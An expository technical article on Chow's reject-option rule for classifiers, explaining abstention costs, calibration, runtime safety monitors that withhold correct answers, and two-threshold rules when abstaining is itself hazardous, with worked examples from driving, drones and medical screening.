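# When Declining to Answer Is Dangerous: State-Dependent Abstention Costs and Chow's Rule

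## What does Chow's rule say, and what does its single abstention cost assume?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may match a scanned character to one of ten digits, or label a camera image "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Most classifiers answer on every input, but one with a reject option can give no answer when its answer is too likely to be wrong. This is called *abstention*, rejection or withholding. Abstention that passes the case to a person or another system is called *deferral*. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe the usual trade-off, in which the remaining answers are more accurate and people have to handle only the few cases the machine leaves to them.

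Chow's rule is the standard criterion for when a classifier should abstain. C. K. Chow developed it in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for machines that read printed characters. Under the rule, a classifier answers when the probability that its best answer is right reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The threshold depends on the costs of an error, a correct answer and an abstention. The *abstention cost* is the expected harm or expense that follows when the model abstains, measured on the same scale as the cost of an error. The usual form of the rule assumes this cost is the same for every input, which is much easier to defend for a machine that sorts cheques than for a car's emergency braking, where no answer may mean no braking.

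### Posterior probability and calibration

The rule works on the *posterior probability* of each class, which is the probability of the class given the input. Bayes' formula gives it as

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid k)\,P(k)}{p(x)},$$

where $P(k)$ is how common class $k$ is overall, $p(x\mid k)$ is how readily class $k$ produces the input $x$, and $p(x)$ is how common that input is across all classes. Suppose a smudged digit has a posterior of 0.70 for "4", 0.25 for "9" and 0.05 for all the other digits together. The best answer is "4", and it has a 0.70 chance of being right. In general the highest posterior is the chance that the best available answer is right, and this is the only number about the input that the single-cost rule needs. Call it $p$.

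A real classifier outputs a confidence score, which its users treat as a posterior probability. *Calibration* is the agreement between that confidence and how often the classifier is right. For example, 80% of the answers that a calibrated classifier gives with 80% confidence are right. If 95% of the answers that a classifier gives with 85% confidence are right, those answers are *underconfident*. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier withholds them even though their true chance of being right is 95%.

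Chow's optimality results apply to exact posteriors, and calibration is a weaker property. If the ten digits are equally common, a reader that answers "4" to every character with 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for telling clear characters from smudged ones.

### Comparing the two expected costs

Let an error cost $C_e$, an abstention $C_r$ and a correct answer $C_c$, with $C_e > C_r > C_c$. If the classifier gives its best answer, it is right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost of answering is

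$$p\,C_c+(1-p)\,C_e.$$

The cost of abstaining is $C_r$, whatever $p$ is. Answering is the cheaper option when the first quantity is below the second, and collecting the terms in $p$ gives

$$p>\frac{C_e-C_r}{C_e-C_c}.$$

With $C_e=10$, $C_r=1$ and $C_c=0$, the threshold is $(10-1)/(10-0)=0.9$. At $p=0.95$, the expected cost of answering is 0.5, which is less than the abstention cost of 1, so the classifier answers. At $p=0.8$, the expected cost of answering is 2, so the classifier abstains. It also abstains on the smudged "4", where the expected cost of answering is 3. At $p=0.9$, the two costs are equal, so either choice is optimal.

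Multiplying all three costs by the same factor, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the threshold where it was. Most later papers therefore set the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of a correct answer to 0. One number remains,

$$c=\frac{C_r-C_c}{C_e-C_c},$$

and the threshold becomes $1-c$. In the example $c=0.1$. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, use this form, and call $c$ a "fixed rejection loss".

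With two classes, the highest posterior $p$ is at least 1/2. Abstaining can reduce the expected loss only if $p$ can fall below the threshold $1-c$, so $c$ must be less than 1/2. With $n$ classes, $p$ can be as low as $1/n$, and the corresponding limit on $c$ in Chow's 1970 paper is $1-1/n$. For ten digits the limit is 0.9, so a classifier could still have reason to abstain at $c=0.85$. Charoenphakdee and colleagues keep $c$ below 1/2 for any number of classes because they consider this suitable for tasks where the aim is to avoid harmful mistakes.

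For a two-class detector, Chow's rule depends on the posterior probability that the target is present. The detector answers "present" if this probability is above $1-c$ and "absent" if it is below $c$. The range in between is the *reject region*, where abstaining has the lowest expected cost. With $c=0.2$, it runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the exact posterior doesn't matter outside this region, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. Because posteriors can be hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks, they used this observation to build a training method that learns only which side of the threshold an input falls on.

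### Errors against rejections

The manager of a reading machine may find it easier to say how many rejects the staff can handle than to assign a cost to each one. Chow's rule also covers this case, because rejecting the inputs with the smallest $p$ gives the fewest errors of any rule that rejects the same share of inputs.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, credit this result to Chow's 1970 paper, but the proof is in an appendix to the 1957 paper. Chow cited it in 1970 and built on it. The proof starts with any rival rule that has the same rejection rate and, wherever the rival answers, replaces its answer with the most probable class. This cannot add errors. The two rules now agree wherever both answer, so they differ only in what they reject. The inputs that Chow's rule rejects and the rival accepts all have $p$ below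 the threshold, while the inputs that the rival rejects and Chow's rule accepts have $p$ at or above it. Since the rejection rates are equal, these two sets have the same total probability. The rival therefore rejects inputs where an answer is more likely to be right and accepts equally probable inputs where it is less likely to be right.

What Chow added in 1970 was an account of how errors and rejections move together as the threshold changes. He wrote $t$ for the quantity that later authors call $c$. Let $R(t)$ be the share of all inputs that the machine rejects and $E(t)$ the share of all inputs that it answers wrongly. As $t$ falls, $R$ rises and $E$ falls, and where the curve is smooth

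$$\frac{dE}{dR}=-t.$$

The reason is that inputs at the edge of the reject region are those whose best answer is wrong with probability $t$. At $t=0.1$, rejecting ten more of these inputs prevents about one error and withholds about nine correct answers. As the error rate falls, preventing each further error means withholding more correct answers, which Chow thought matched common experience with reading machines. He also showed that $t$ is an upper bound on the error rate, so a machine with exact posteriors and $t=0.1$ answers at most 10% of its inputs wrongly, and usually far fewer.

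One of his examples gives a feel for the amounts. Two equally common classes each produce a measurement with a normal distribution. The spread is the same for both, and the means lie $s$ standard deviations apart. The machine rejects any measurement within $\frac{1}{s}\ln(\frac{1}{t}-1)$ standard deviations of the midpoint, and its error rate is

$$E(t)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{s}{2}-\frac{1}{s}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{t}-1\right)\right),$$

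where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting $s=2$ gives these values:

| Abstention cost $c$ (Chow's $t$) | Threshold on $p$ | Share of inputs rejected | Share of inputs answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 33.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 52.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 90.2% | 0.05% |

At $c=0.1$ the machine rejects just over half of its inputs, and it would have classified about 73% of those correctly. This is still the cheapest policy at the stated prices. With an error at 10 and an abstention at 1, the average cost per input is 1.59 if the machine answers everything and 0.70 if it follows the rule. (The last column counts errors among all inputs. Among the inputs that the machine does answer, 3.7% of the answers are wrong at $c=0.1$.)

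The curve need not be smooth. In Chow's second example, two uniform distributions overlap, and every input in the overlap has the same highest posterior, 2/3. With a single threshold, the classifier can either reject nothing and err on 1/8 of the inputs, or reject the whole overlap, 3/8 of the inputs, and make no errors. Any $c$ below 1/3 leads it to reject the overlap, so in a problem like this one we don't need to know the abstention cost precisely.

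The slope relation also has a practical use, and it shows how much rests on the posteriors being exact. Integrating it gives

$$E(t)=-\int_0^t u\,dR(u),$$

so an operator can calculate the error rate from the rejection counts alone. Chow recommended this because the machine can tally its own rejects, while finding its errors takes human inspection. But the calculation takes the machine's word for $p$. If the posteriors are off, the computed error rate is off too, and the rejection counts give no sign of it. Chow's own check was to measure the errors anyway, laboriously, and compare the measured curve with the theoretical one. A mismatch means that the assumed distributions are wrong. Fumera and colleagues showed that with misestimated posteriors the rule can lose its optimality altogether.

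Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the classes overlap or the model fits badly, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity but not novelty, even when the posteriors are exact. The posteriors sum to one over the known classes, so an input that belongs to none of them can still receive a high posterior for one. For example, a digit classifier may assign a high probability of being a zero to an image of a coffee stain.

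### How general Chow's costs were

Chow's 1957 problem came from office automation, where banks and businesses wanted machines to read numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques and similar documents. A read head turned each magnetized character into an electrical signal, and the recognition system compared samples of this signal with what each possible character would produce. Worn printing and noise in the device made some signals ambiguous. Chow's design had one channel for each character and one for rejection. Each channel computed a quantity proportional to the expected cost of its decision, and the system chose the decision with the lowest expected cost. In 1970, Chow wrote that rejected patterns went to exceptional handling, "such as rescan or manual inspection".

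Chow's 1957 paper let costs vary with both the character and the system's response. Reading character $i$ as character $j$ had weight $w_{ij}$, and Chow remarked that registering a four as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a nine. Rejecting character $i$ had weight $w_{i0}$, so the weight for rejecting a four could differ from the weight for rejecting a nine. Chow required only that, for each character, a misreading weigh more than a rejection and a rejection more than a correct reading. He expected misreadings to weigh much more than correct readings, since the main worry in such a system was undetected errors.

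The familiar rule is a special case in that paper. If every misreading has the same weight $w_m$, every rejection the same weight $w_r$ and every correct reading the same weight $w_c$, the threshold on the highest posterior is $(w_m-w_r)/(w_m-w_c)$. This is the formula derived above with different symbols.

Chow's general theory, which he developed first, does not require a constant abstention cost. In 1970 he adopted the constant-cost case as his working assumption, treating all errors alike, all rejects alike and all correct recognitions alike. He also introduced the scaling in which a correct answer costs 0 and an error costs 1. Later authors mostly relied on this 1970 paper. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) credits the cost-based model to it, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues use the name "Chow's rule" for the version with a single $c$. The earlier paper is still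 recognized, however. VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, part of a computer-vision bibliography, lists it with the note "First introduction of Rejection in the classification problem".

Chow's general weights of 1957 still depend only on the true character and the decision, and he treated them as given in advance. They do not include the *operating state*, the conditions that determine what an abstention leads to, such as the time left or the workload of the person who would take over.

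### What a constant cost assumes

A single $C_r$ has to cover everything that happens after the machine gives no answer. A clerk or a second machine must take the case before the delay matters. A cheque in a tray does not change while it waits, so an hour more or less usually makes little difference to the cost of the reject.

The abstention cost must also be the same for every input and every true class. This roughly holds for digits, since a clerk spends about as long on a smudged four as on a smudged nine. It would not hold if leaving one class unread did much more damage than leaving another.

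Finally, the cost of a reject must stay constant, so that the five-hundredth of the day costs no more than the first, however long the queue has grown. This is the weakest of the assumptions, even in ordinary pattern recognition. Fumera and colleagues noted that handling a high rate of rejects there usually takes too much time to be practical. Once the clerk falls behind, each new reject delays all the others.

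In the example with two normal distributions, whether abstaining helps depends on the assumed abstention cost. The threshold of 0.9 cut the average cost from 1.59 to 0.70 per input if each abstention costs 1. If each one costs 5 instead, because nobody is at the desk, the same machine with the same threshold costs 2.79 per input, well above the 1.59 of a machine that answers everything. With $C_e=10$ and $C_r=5$, the formula puts the threshold at 0.5, so a two-class machine should never abstain.

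## How can withholding a correct answer be a hazard?

A classifier with a reject option can give or withhold its best answer, and that answer can be right or wrong, so each input has four possible outcomes. Chow's reject rate combines the wrong answers that were better withheld with the right answers that somebody could have used. When a cheque reader withholds a right answer, a clerk loses a little time. But if a machine needs the answer to avoid an accident, withholding a right answer can do as much harm as giving a wrong one.

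### Counting the four outcomes

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, sort the outputs of image classifiers by confidence. The surrounding system uses an answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise switches to a fallback mode.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, ran an experiment that gives a figure for each outcome. They trained a small neural network to sort photographs into ten classes and added a runtime monitor, a separate component that accepts or rejects each of the network's answers. The monitor rejected images with unusual features, and the test included images with altered brightness. Their results work out as follows for every 1,000 images:

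| | Answered | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 372 | 304 |
| Wrong | 140 | 184 |

Without the monitor, the network is right on 676 of 1,000 images, or 67.6%. With it, the network answers 512 images and is right on 372 of them, or 72.7%. But to stop 184 wrong answers, the monitor also withholds 304 right ones, which is 45% of all the network's right answers. Accuracy on answered images doesn't reflect this loss, since it would be 72.7% whether the 488 withheld answers were all wrong or all right.

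Henne and colleagues propose two measures that divide by all inputs instead. The *remaining accuracy rate* is the share of all inputs that the system answers correctly, here 37.2%. The *remaining error rate* is the share that it answers wrongly, here 14.0%. The network's original accuracy was 67.6%, so the system withholds a correct answer on 67.6% − 37.2% = 30.4% of inputs.

On the same collection of photographs, Henne and colleagues found that they could cut wrong answers from almost 12% of all images to 2% if they accepted correct answers on only 75%. The original accuracy was about 88%, so the system withheld correct answers on about 13% of all images. More than half of the withheld answers were correct, even though accuracy on the answered images would be 97%.

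In their simplest version, Guerin and colleagues' three measures are *safety gain*, the share of inputs where the monitor stops a wrong answer (0.184 in the table), *residual hazard*, the share where a wrong answer gets through (0.140), and *availability cost*, the share where the monitor withholds a right answer (0.304). These have to be read together. A second monitor in the experiment had an availability cost of only 0.154, but its safety gain was 0.074 and its residual hazard was 0.251. It withheld about 23% of both right and wrong answers, so rejecting the same share of images at random would have worked just as well.

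Some evaluations still count withheld correct answers and withheld wrong answers together. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) sorts recordings into "correctly trusted", "wrongly trusted" and "alerted". The "alerted" category includes every recording the monitor flags, whether or not the detector was right about it.

### Availability and safety

The general definitions of the three measures cover what happens after each answer. Let $f$ be the classifier, $m$ the monitor and $f^*$ a classifier that is always right. The safety return $R^S$ adds up how safe the system is in the period after an input, and the mission return $R^M$ adds up how much of its job it gets done. Averaging over inputs,

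$$SG=\mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{(f,m)}-R^S_f\big],\qquad RH=\mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*}-R^S_{(f,m)}\big],\qquad AC=\mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f-R^M_{(f,m)}\big].$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of using the classifier with no monitor.

The simple version behind the table assigns a safety return of 0 to a wrong answer that gets through and 1 to everything else. Withholding a right answer can therefore reduce availability but never safety. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also treat unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability rather than of safety. This treatment is reasonable only if the system is safe without the answer.

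### The default action

When a model withholds an answer, the surrounding system still does something, and whether withholding is safe depends on this *default action*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) mentions two common responses to a flagged input: a safe fallback routine and an alert to the user. If no response is planned, the system usually keeps doing what it was doing.

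Suppose a detector reports whether an obstacle ahead of a vehicle is "present" or "absent", and the vehicle carries on by default if the detector abstains. Abstaining then has the same effect as answering "absent". This does no harm if the withheld answer was a correct "absent", but if it was a correct "present", the effect is that of a *missed detection*, which is answering "absent" when the obstacle is there.

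If the vehicle stops by default, abstaining has the same effect as answering "present". Withholding a correct "present" therefore does no harm, but withholding a correct "absent" has the same effect as a *false alarm*, which is answering "present" when nothing is there.

With either default, abstaining leads to the same action as one of the two answers, so its expected cost can't be lower than that of the better answer. A reject option is useful when abstaining leads to a third action. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a vehicle whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, which may let the system recognize the object.

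Stopping at every alarm can cause large delays. When Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that braked at every alarm, the monitor prevented half of the accidents but reduced availability by 80%. Their experiment with emergency drone landings shows that stopping can also be dangerous in itself.

In that experiment, a drone that has lost track of its position must land in a city. A neural network labels each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the system picks candidate landing zones that look safe. A monitor then examines these zones at higher resolution and rejects any that contain a forbidden pixel. If none remain, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, whatever is below.

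When the researchers scored the monitor on catching bad zones, the safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard 0.195, so it removed about 80% of the hazard. When they scored the safety of the zone finally selected, the figures were 0.108 and 0.212, so it removed only about a third. They attribute the difference to good zones that the monitor rejected, since there may be no other safe place to land. The network had correctly judged these zones safe, and withholding its answer reduced safety as well as availability. The safety gain can even be negative, meaning the drone would have been safer without the monitor.

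### Why systems withhold right answers

Under Chow's rule, a system withholds some correct answers by design, because abstaining has a lower expected loss than answering when the chance of an error is too high. A system can also withhold an answer that the rule would have it give, because its confidence estimate understates the chance that the answer is correct.

A system may withhold correct answers because its confidence estimates are poorly calibrated. Neural networks are better known for overconfidence, but some methods of estimating confidence produce estimates that are too low. Henne and colleagues compared five methods, and two of them, evidential deep learning and learned confidence, often gave low confidence to correct outputs. In learned confidence, the network has a separate output for its confidence. When that output is low during training, the network gets a hint about the right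 answer but also incurs a penalty. Both methods also gave low confidence to most of the wrong answers, so a team that checks only the remaining error rate may find them attractive.

Confidence can also become too low when a model moves to a new setting. The National Academies report says calibration takes comparatively little data, but this data must closely resemble the data the model will be used on. One of its examples is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

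To see how this can produce underconfidence, suppose that 1% of patients at the first hospital have a certain disease. A scan shows a pattern that is 99 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. By Bayes' formula, the chance that this patient has the disease is

$$\frac{0.01\times 99}{0.01\times 99+0.99\times 1}=0.5.$$

At the second hospital 10% of patients have the disease, and the same scan gives

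$$\frac{0.10\times 99}{0.10\times 99+0.90\times 1}\approx 0.92.$$

A model that still assumes its patients are like the first hospital's would output a 0.5 probability of disease. With a threshold of 0.9, it would abstain even though the answer "disease" has a 92% chance of being right.

A monitor can also withhold an answer in which the model is fully confident. Many monitors reject inputs that differ from the training data because models tend to do worse on them. But Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones. One of their monitors measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme for the training set. It runs before the model does, so it rejects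 an unusually bright image whether or not the model would have handled it correctly.

Such monitors can also become unreliable in changed conditions. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar objects on images with changes such as weather or sensor noise. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one. For some detectors, AUROC dropped to around 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

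A monitor that rejects every image taken in fog withholds useful answers if the model is right on 95% of them, because that accuracy is not a coincidence. But there is a good argument against counting every withheld right answer as a mistake. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that changed conditions can leave a classification task without a well-defined answer. A correct label may then be a coincidence, and the system should discard it. To tell the two situations apart, a team has to measure how often the model is right on the inputs its monitor rejects.

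### A measurement on runway images

Dario and colleagues measured how often this happens in a system that locates the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. They counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported a false one or placed the runway's outline too inaccurately. It was wrong on about 20% of the images.

They then put three monitors in series. One checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the range the system was designed for. Another checked brightness and other image properties, as described above. The last compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections in training.

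Together the monitors rejected about half of the images that caused errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3, which the paper describes as the proportion of safe situations that the monitor wrongly rejects. For every 1,000 images, the monitors therefore stopped about 100 wrong answers. They also withheld about 300 right ones if the 0.3 is a share of all images, or about 240 if it is a share of the images that the model got right.

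The rate in a working aircraft could be different, because the images were synthetic and the researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate their framework. Some of the test images also lay outside the approach range the system was designed for, where rejection is deliberate. Dario and colleagues count withheld correct answers as lost availability. Whether withholding them is also dangerous depends on what the aircraft does when it has no runway position.

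### Applying the guideword "no"

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazard analysis* is a systematic search for the ways a system can reach a state that may cause harm. Analysts also rate each hazard, which for road vehicles they do by severity, exposure and controllability.

One long-established method is the Hazard and Operability Analysis, or HAZOP, which engineers first developed for the chemical industry. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to systems that contain machine learning. A team of experts divides the system into parts and reviews what each part is meant to do. They then apply *guidewords* to each function or output. These are short prompts, such as "no", "late" or "more", that help the team imagine deviations from what the designers intended. "No" means the complete absence of what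 was intended. For each deviation, the team records the hazard that could result, the possible causes and ways to prevent or limit the hazard.

Their example is an underwater vehicle that must find and enter a dock. A camera sends images to a neural network that detects and locates objects, and the vehicle uses their locations to plan its path. Applying "no" to the vehicle's action gives the deviation "no action". The hazard is an erratic trajectory, because a vehicle that takes no action drifts with the current and may enter an unsafe area. The team also applied "no" to localization, in which case the vehicle loses its estimate of its position.

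Qi and colleagues list missing sensor data and broken hardware among the causes of these deviations, but not a model that declines to answer. If the network abstains, the path planner has no location to work with, just as when the camera fails. The same hazard can follow, so abstention belongs on the list.

Counting abstention as a hazard affects which safeguards will work. The paper suggests a camera health monitor that checks for blank images, but this would not help with abstention, because the camera is working and the images are not blank. A second guidance system based on sound could help with both blank images and abstention. So could another of the paper's suggestions, keeping the maximum safe distance when uncertain, which amounts to choosing a safer default action.

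### Hazard contribution modes

Applying "no" finds hazards that come from a missing output. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, classify the ways in which a learned component's output can lead to a hazard. They ask whether the component is performing as its developers expected from requirements and validation, and whether its output is accurate. This gives four *hazard contribution modes*:

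| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly measures the distance to lane markings, but they are old markings that no longer apply |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone on a head-on course banks left, as it learned to do, when the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
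| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

Accurate output can be hazardous because accuracy and safety are judged against different standards. Smith and colleagues judge accuracy against the true or optimal value, and safety against a limit on the state of the whole system. Looking only for model errors would miss both of the modes in which the output is accurate.

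Smith and colleagues do not list abstention among these modes, so treating a withheld correct answer as a hazard contribution mode extends their scheme. The extension fits their central idea, because the system enters a hazardous state even though the model's answer is correct. However, their modes describe outputs, and a withheld answer is never output. If the component under analysis is the classifier alone, its answer is accurate, but if the component also includes the reject rule, its output is "no answer", which an analyst could reasonably call an error. Either classification works as long as the analysis includes the case.

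Abstentions can also be expected or unexpected. If validation showed that a model abstains on 5% of its inputs, engineers can expect that rate and design a default action for those cases. If fog raises the rate to 60%, the system may take its default action far more often than anyone planned for. Smith and colleagues expect that handling unexpected modes will depend more on detection and recovery while the system is running.

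Their paper treats withholding as a safeguard. They suggest masking an output that exceeds its safety limit, or disengaging the output or the whole component. This prevents harm only if the default action is safer than the output it replaces. A team that adds such a safeguard therefore also needs to apply "no" to the masked output and check what the system would do without that output in each operating state.

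## What replaces the fixed threshold when the abstention cost varies?

The comparison behind Chow's rule still works when the abstention cost varies by situation. The classifier compares the expected cost of its best answer with the current cost of abstaining, so the threshold varies too. The abstention cost may also depend on the true class, which is unknown when the classifier decides. In that case, a two-class detector needs two separate thresholds, and in some situations it should never abstain.

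### A cost for each operating state

Let $s$ be the operating state, such as the speed of a vehicle or the number of cases waiting for a clerk. Each of Chow's three costs may differ between states, so the scaled abstention cost becomes

$$c(s)=\frac{C_r(s)-C_c(s)}{C_e(s)-C_c(s)},$$

and the classifier answers when $p>1-c(s)$.

Chow's rule still holds when the abstention cost varies, because the decision on one input affects only that input's share of the total cost. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, derives the rule by writing the expected cost as an average over inputs and minimizing it at each input separately. This argument allows the abstention cost to differ between inputs. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, write the cost as a function of the input, $c(x)$, and give Chow's threshold as $1-c(x)$.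 They also extend the rule to models that predict a number, such as a distance. With squared-error loss, the best policy is to abstain when the variance of the true number, given the input, exceeds $c(x)$.

Suppose $c(s)$ is 0.05 when a driver is watching the road and 0.4 when the driver would first have to look up. With the attentive driver, a two-class detector should abstain when the posterior probability of an obstacle is between 0.05 and 0.95. With the distracted driver, it should abstain only between 0.4 and 0.6. If the probability is 0.8, the detector should therefore abstain with the attentive driver and answer "present" with the distracted one.

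A more dangerous state doesn't always require a different threshold. If a higher speed makes both errors and abstentions ten times as costly, and correct answers still have zero cost, $c(s)$ stays the same.

The posterior also has to depend on the state, as in the two-hospital example. A detector that does not account for pedestrians being much more common in a town centre than on a motorway can be calibrated on average but underconfident in one place and overconfident in the other.

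If the system doesn't know the operating state, it can use the average abstention cost over the possible states. For example, if the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and the error cost is the same in both states, the average $c$ is 0.225 and the threshold is 0.775. The calculation has to include any effect of one abstention on later ones, as in a growing queue.

### When the cost depends on the truth

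Even within one operating state, the cost of abstaining can depend on what is really there. If a car's detector abstains at 50 km/h, the car may lose a few seconds when the road is empty but hit someone when a person is in the road. Chow's 1957 weights already allowed for such differences.

For a detector that answers "present" or "absent", let a missed detection cost $M$ and a false alarm cost $F$. Abstaining costs $a_1$ if the thing is present and $a_0$ if it is absent, and correct answers cost nothing:

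| | Thing is present | Thing is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "present" | 0 | $F$ |
| Answer "absent" | $M$ | 0 |
| Abstain | $a_1$ | $a_0$ |

The costs $a_1$ and $a_0$ account for everything that follows an abstention, including the chance that a second look settles the question in time. All four costs can vary with the operating state.

Let $q$ be the posterior probability that the thing is present. The expected costs are

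$$\text{"present"}: F(1-q),\qquad \text{"absent"}: Mq,\qquad \text{abstain}: a_1q+a_0(1-q).$$

Answering "present" is cheaper than abstaining when $F(1-q)<a_1q+a_0(1-q)$. Moving the terms in $1-q$ to the left gives $(F-a_0)(1-q)<a_1q$, and therefore

$$q>\frac{F-a_0}{F-a_0+a_1}.$$

Answering "absent" is cheaper than abstaining when $Mq<a_1q+a_0(1-q)$, which gives $(M-a_1)q<a_0(1-q)$, and therefore

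$$q<\frac{a_0}{a_0+M-a_1}.$$

If the lower threshold is below the upper one, the detector abstains between them. (The derivation assumes that $a_1$ is positive and less than $M$, and that $a_0$ is less than $F$.)

With $M=F=1$ and $a_1=a_0=c$, the thresholds are $1-c$ and $c$, as in Chow's rule. If $a_1=a_0=a$ but the two errors have different costs, the thresholds become $1-a/F$ and $a/M$. When a missed detection is much worse than a false alarm, reporting "absent" therefore requires much stronger evidence than reporting "present".

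### When a reject region exists

Abstaining has the most to offer when the two answers are equally costly. This happens at $q=F/(F+M)$, where either answer has an expected cost of $MF/(M+F)$. Abstaining at the same point costs $(a_1F+a_0M)/(M+F)$. It is the cheaper option if $a_1F+a_0M<MF$, and dividing by $MF$ gives

$$\frac{a_1}{M}+\frac{a_0}{F}<1.$$

The first fraction compares abstaining with a missed detection, and the second compares it with a false alarm. If they add up to 1 or more, abstaining is never better than the answer with the lower expected loss, at any posterior. The detector should then use the single threshold $F/(F+M)$. With $M=F=1$ and $a_1=a_0=c$, abstaining can be the best choice only if $2c<1$, which is the familiar limit of 1/2 on $c$.

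When the default action is the same as one of the answers, the sum equals its limit of 1. Carrying on gives $a_1=M$ and $a_0=0$, and braking gives $a_1=0$ and $a_0=F$.

Even if abstaining costs less than the corresponding error whether or not the thing is present, it may never be the best choice. For example, if $a_1$ is 60% of $M$ and $a_0$ is 50% of $F$, the two ratios sum to 1.1, which is more than 1, so the detector should always answer.

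Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derives the rule for six separate costs, including costs for correct answers. In Hu's version of the condition, the threshold for a detector without a reject option must lie between the two rejection thresholds. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, had already given an equivalent condition in terms of slopes on a graph of correct detections against false alarms, though Hu thought nobody had reported the general constraint before.

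### A numerical example

In this invented example, a false alarm costs $F=1$ and a missed detection costs $M=20$. The system handles abstentions reasonably safely, so $a_1=1$ and $a_0=0.05$. The upper threshold is $0.95/1.95=0.487$ and the lower threshold is $0.05/19.05=0.0026$.

Suppose the posterior probability that the thing is present is 0.30. The expected costs are:

- Answering "present": $0.70\times1=0.70$
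- Answering "absent": $0.30\times20=6$
- Abstaining: $0.30\times1+0.70\times0.05=0.335$

Abstaining has the lowest cost, less than half that of answering "present". Answering "absent" has by far the highest cost, even though "absent" is the more probable class.

If the system does nothing when the detector abstains, abstaining has the same consequences as answering "absent", so $a_1=20$ and $a_0=0$. The reject region vanishes, and the single threshold is $1/21$, or about 0.048. At a posterior of 0.30, abstaining has an expected cost of 6 and answering "present" has an expected cost of 0.70, so the detector should answer "present". With the old threshold of 0.487, it would abstain.

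With $a_0$ fixed at 0.05, the thresholds change as follows when abstaining becomes more dangerous in the presence of the target:

| $a_1$ | Say "absent" below | Say "present" above | Best choice at $q=0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.826 | Abstain |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.487 | Abstain |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.160 | "Present" |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.087 | "Present" |
| 19 | 0.048 | 0.048 | "Present" |

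Most of the change is in the upper threshold. As an abstention becomes more likely to end in an accident, the detector should answer "present" on weaker evidence, while "absent" still requires a posterior close to zero. By contrast, raising Chow's single $c$ narrows the reject region equally from both sides. At a posterior of 0.30, the best choice changes from abstaining to answering "present" when $a_1$ reaches about 2.2.

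### Losing the benefit of a right answer

Tortorella tested the two-threshold rule on medical records from 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes. A small neural network scored each woman, and Tortorella tried seven sets of costs. The rejection cost was 12.5 in all seven, but a reject option was worth having in only three.

Tortorella also gave correct answers a value, which a rejection loses. In one set of values, correctly detecting diabetes was worth 50 and correctly clearing a healthy woman was worth 25. A missed case cost 50 and a false alarm cost 25. Measured from the value of a correct answer, $M$ is 100 and $F$ is 50. Rejecting a woman with diabetes loses the benefit of 50 and adds the rejection charge of 12.5, so $a_1$ is 62.5. For a healthy woman, $a_0$ is 37.5. The fractions $a_1/M$ and $a_0/F$ are 0.625 and 0.75. Their sum is 1.375, which is greater than 1, so the system should never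 reject.

Tortorella's next set doubles only the penalties for errors, raising $M$ to 150 and $F$ to 75. The sum falls to 0.92, and a reject option becomes worthwhile. A team that counts only the direct expense of handling a reject would abstain too often, because it leaves out the value of the correct answers it withholds.

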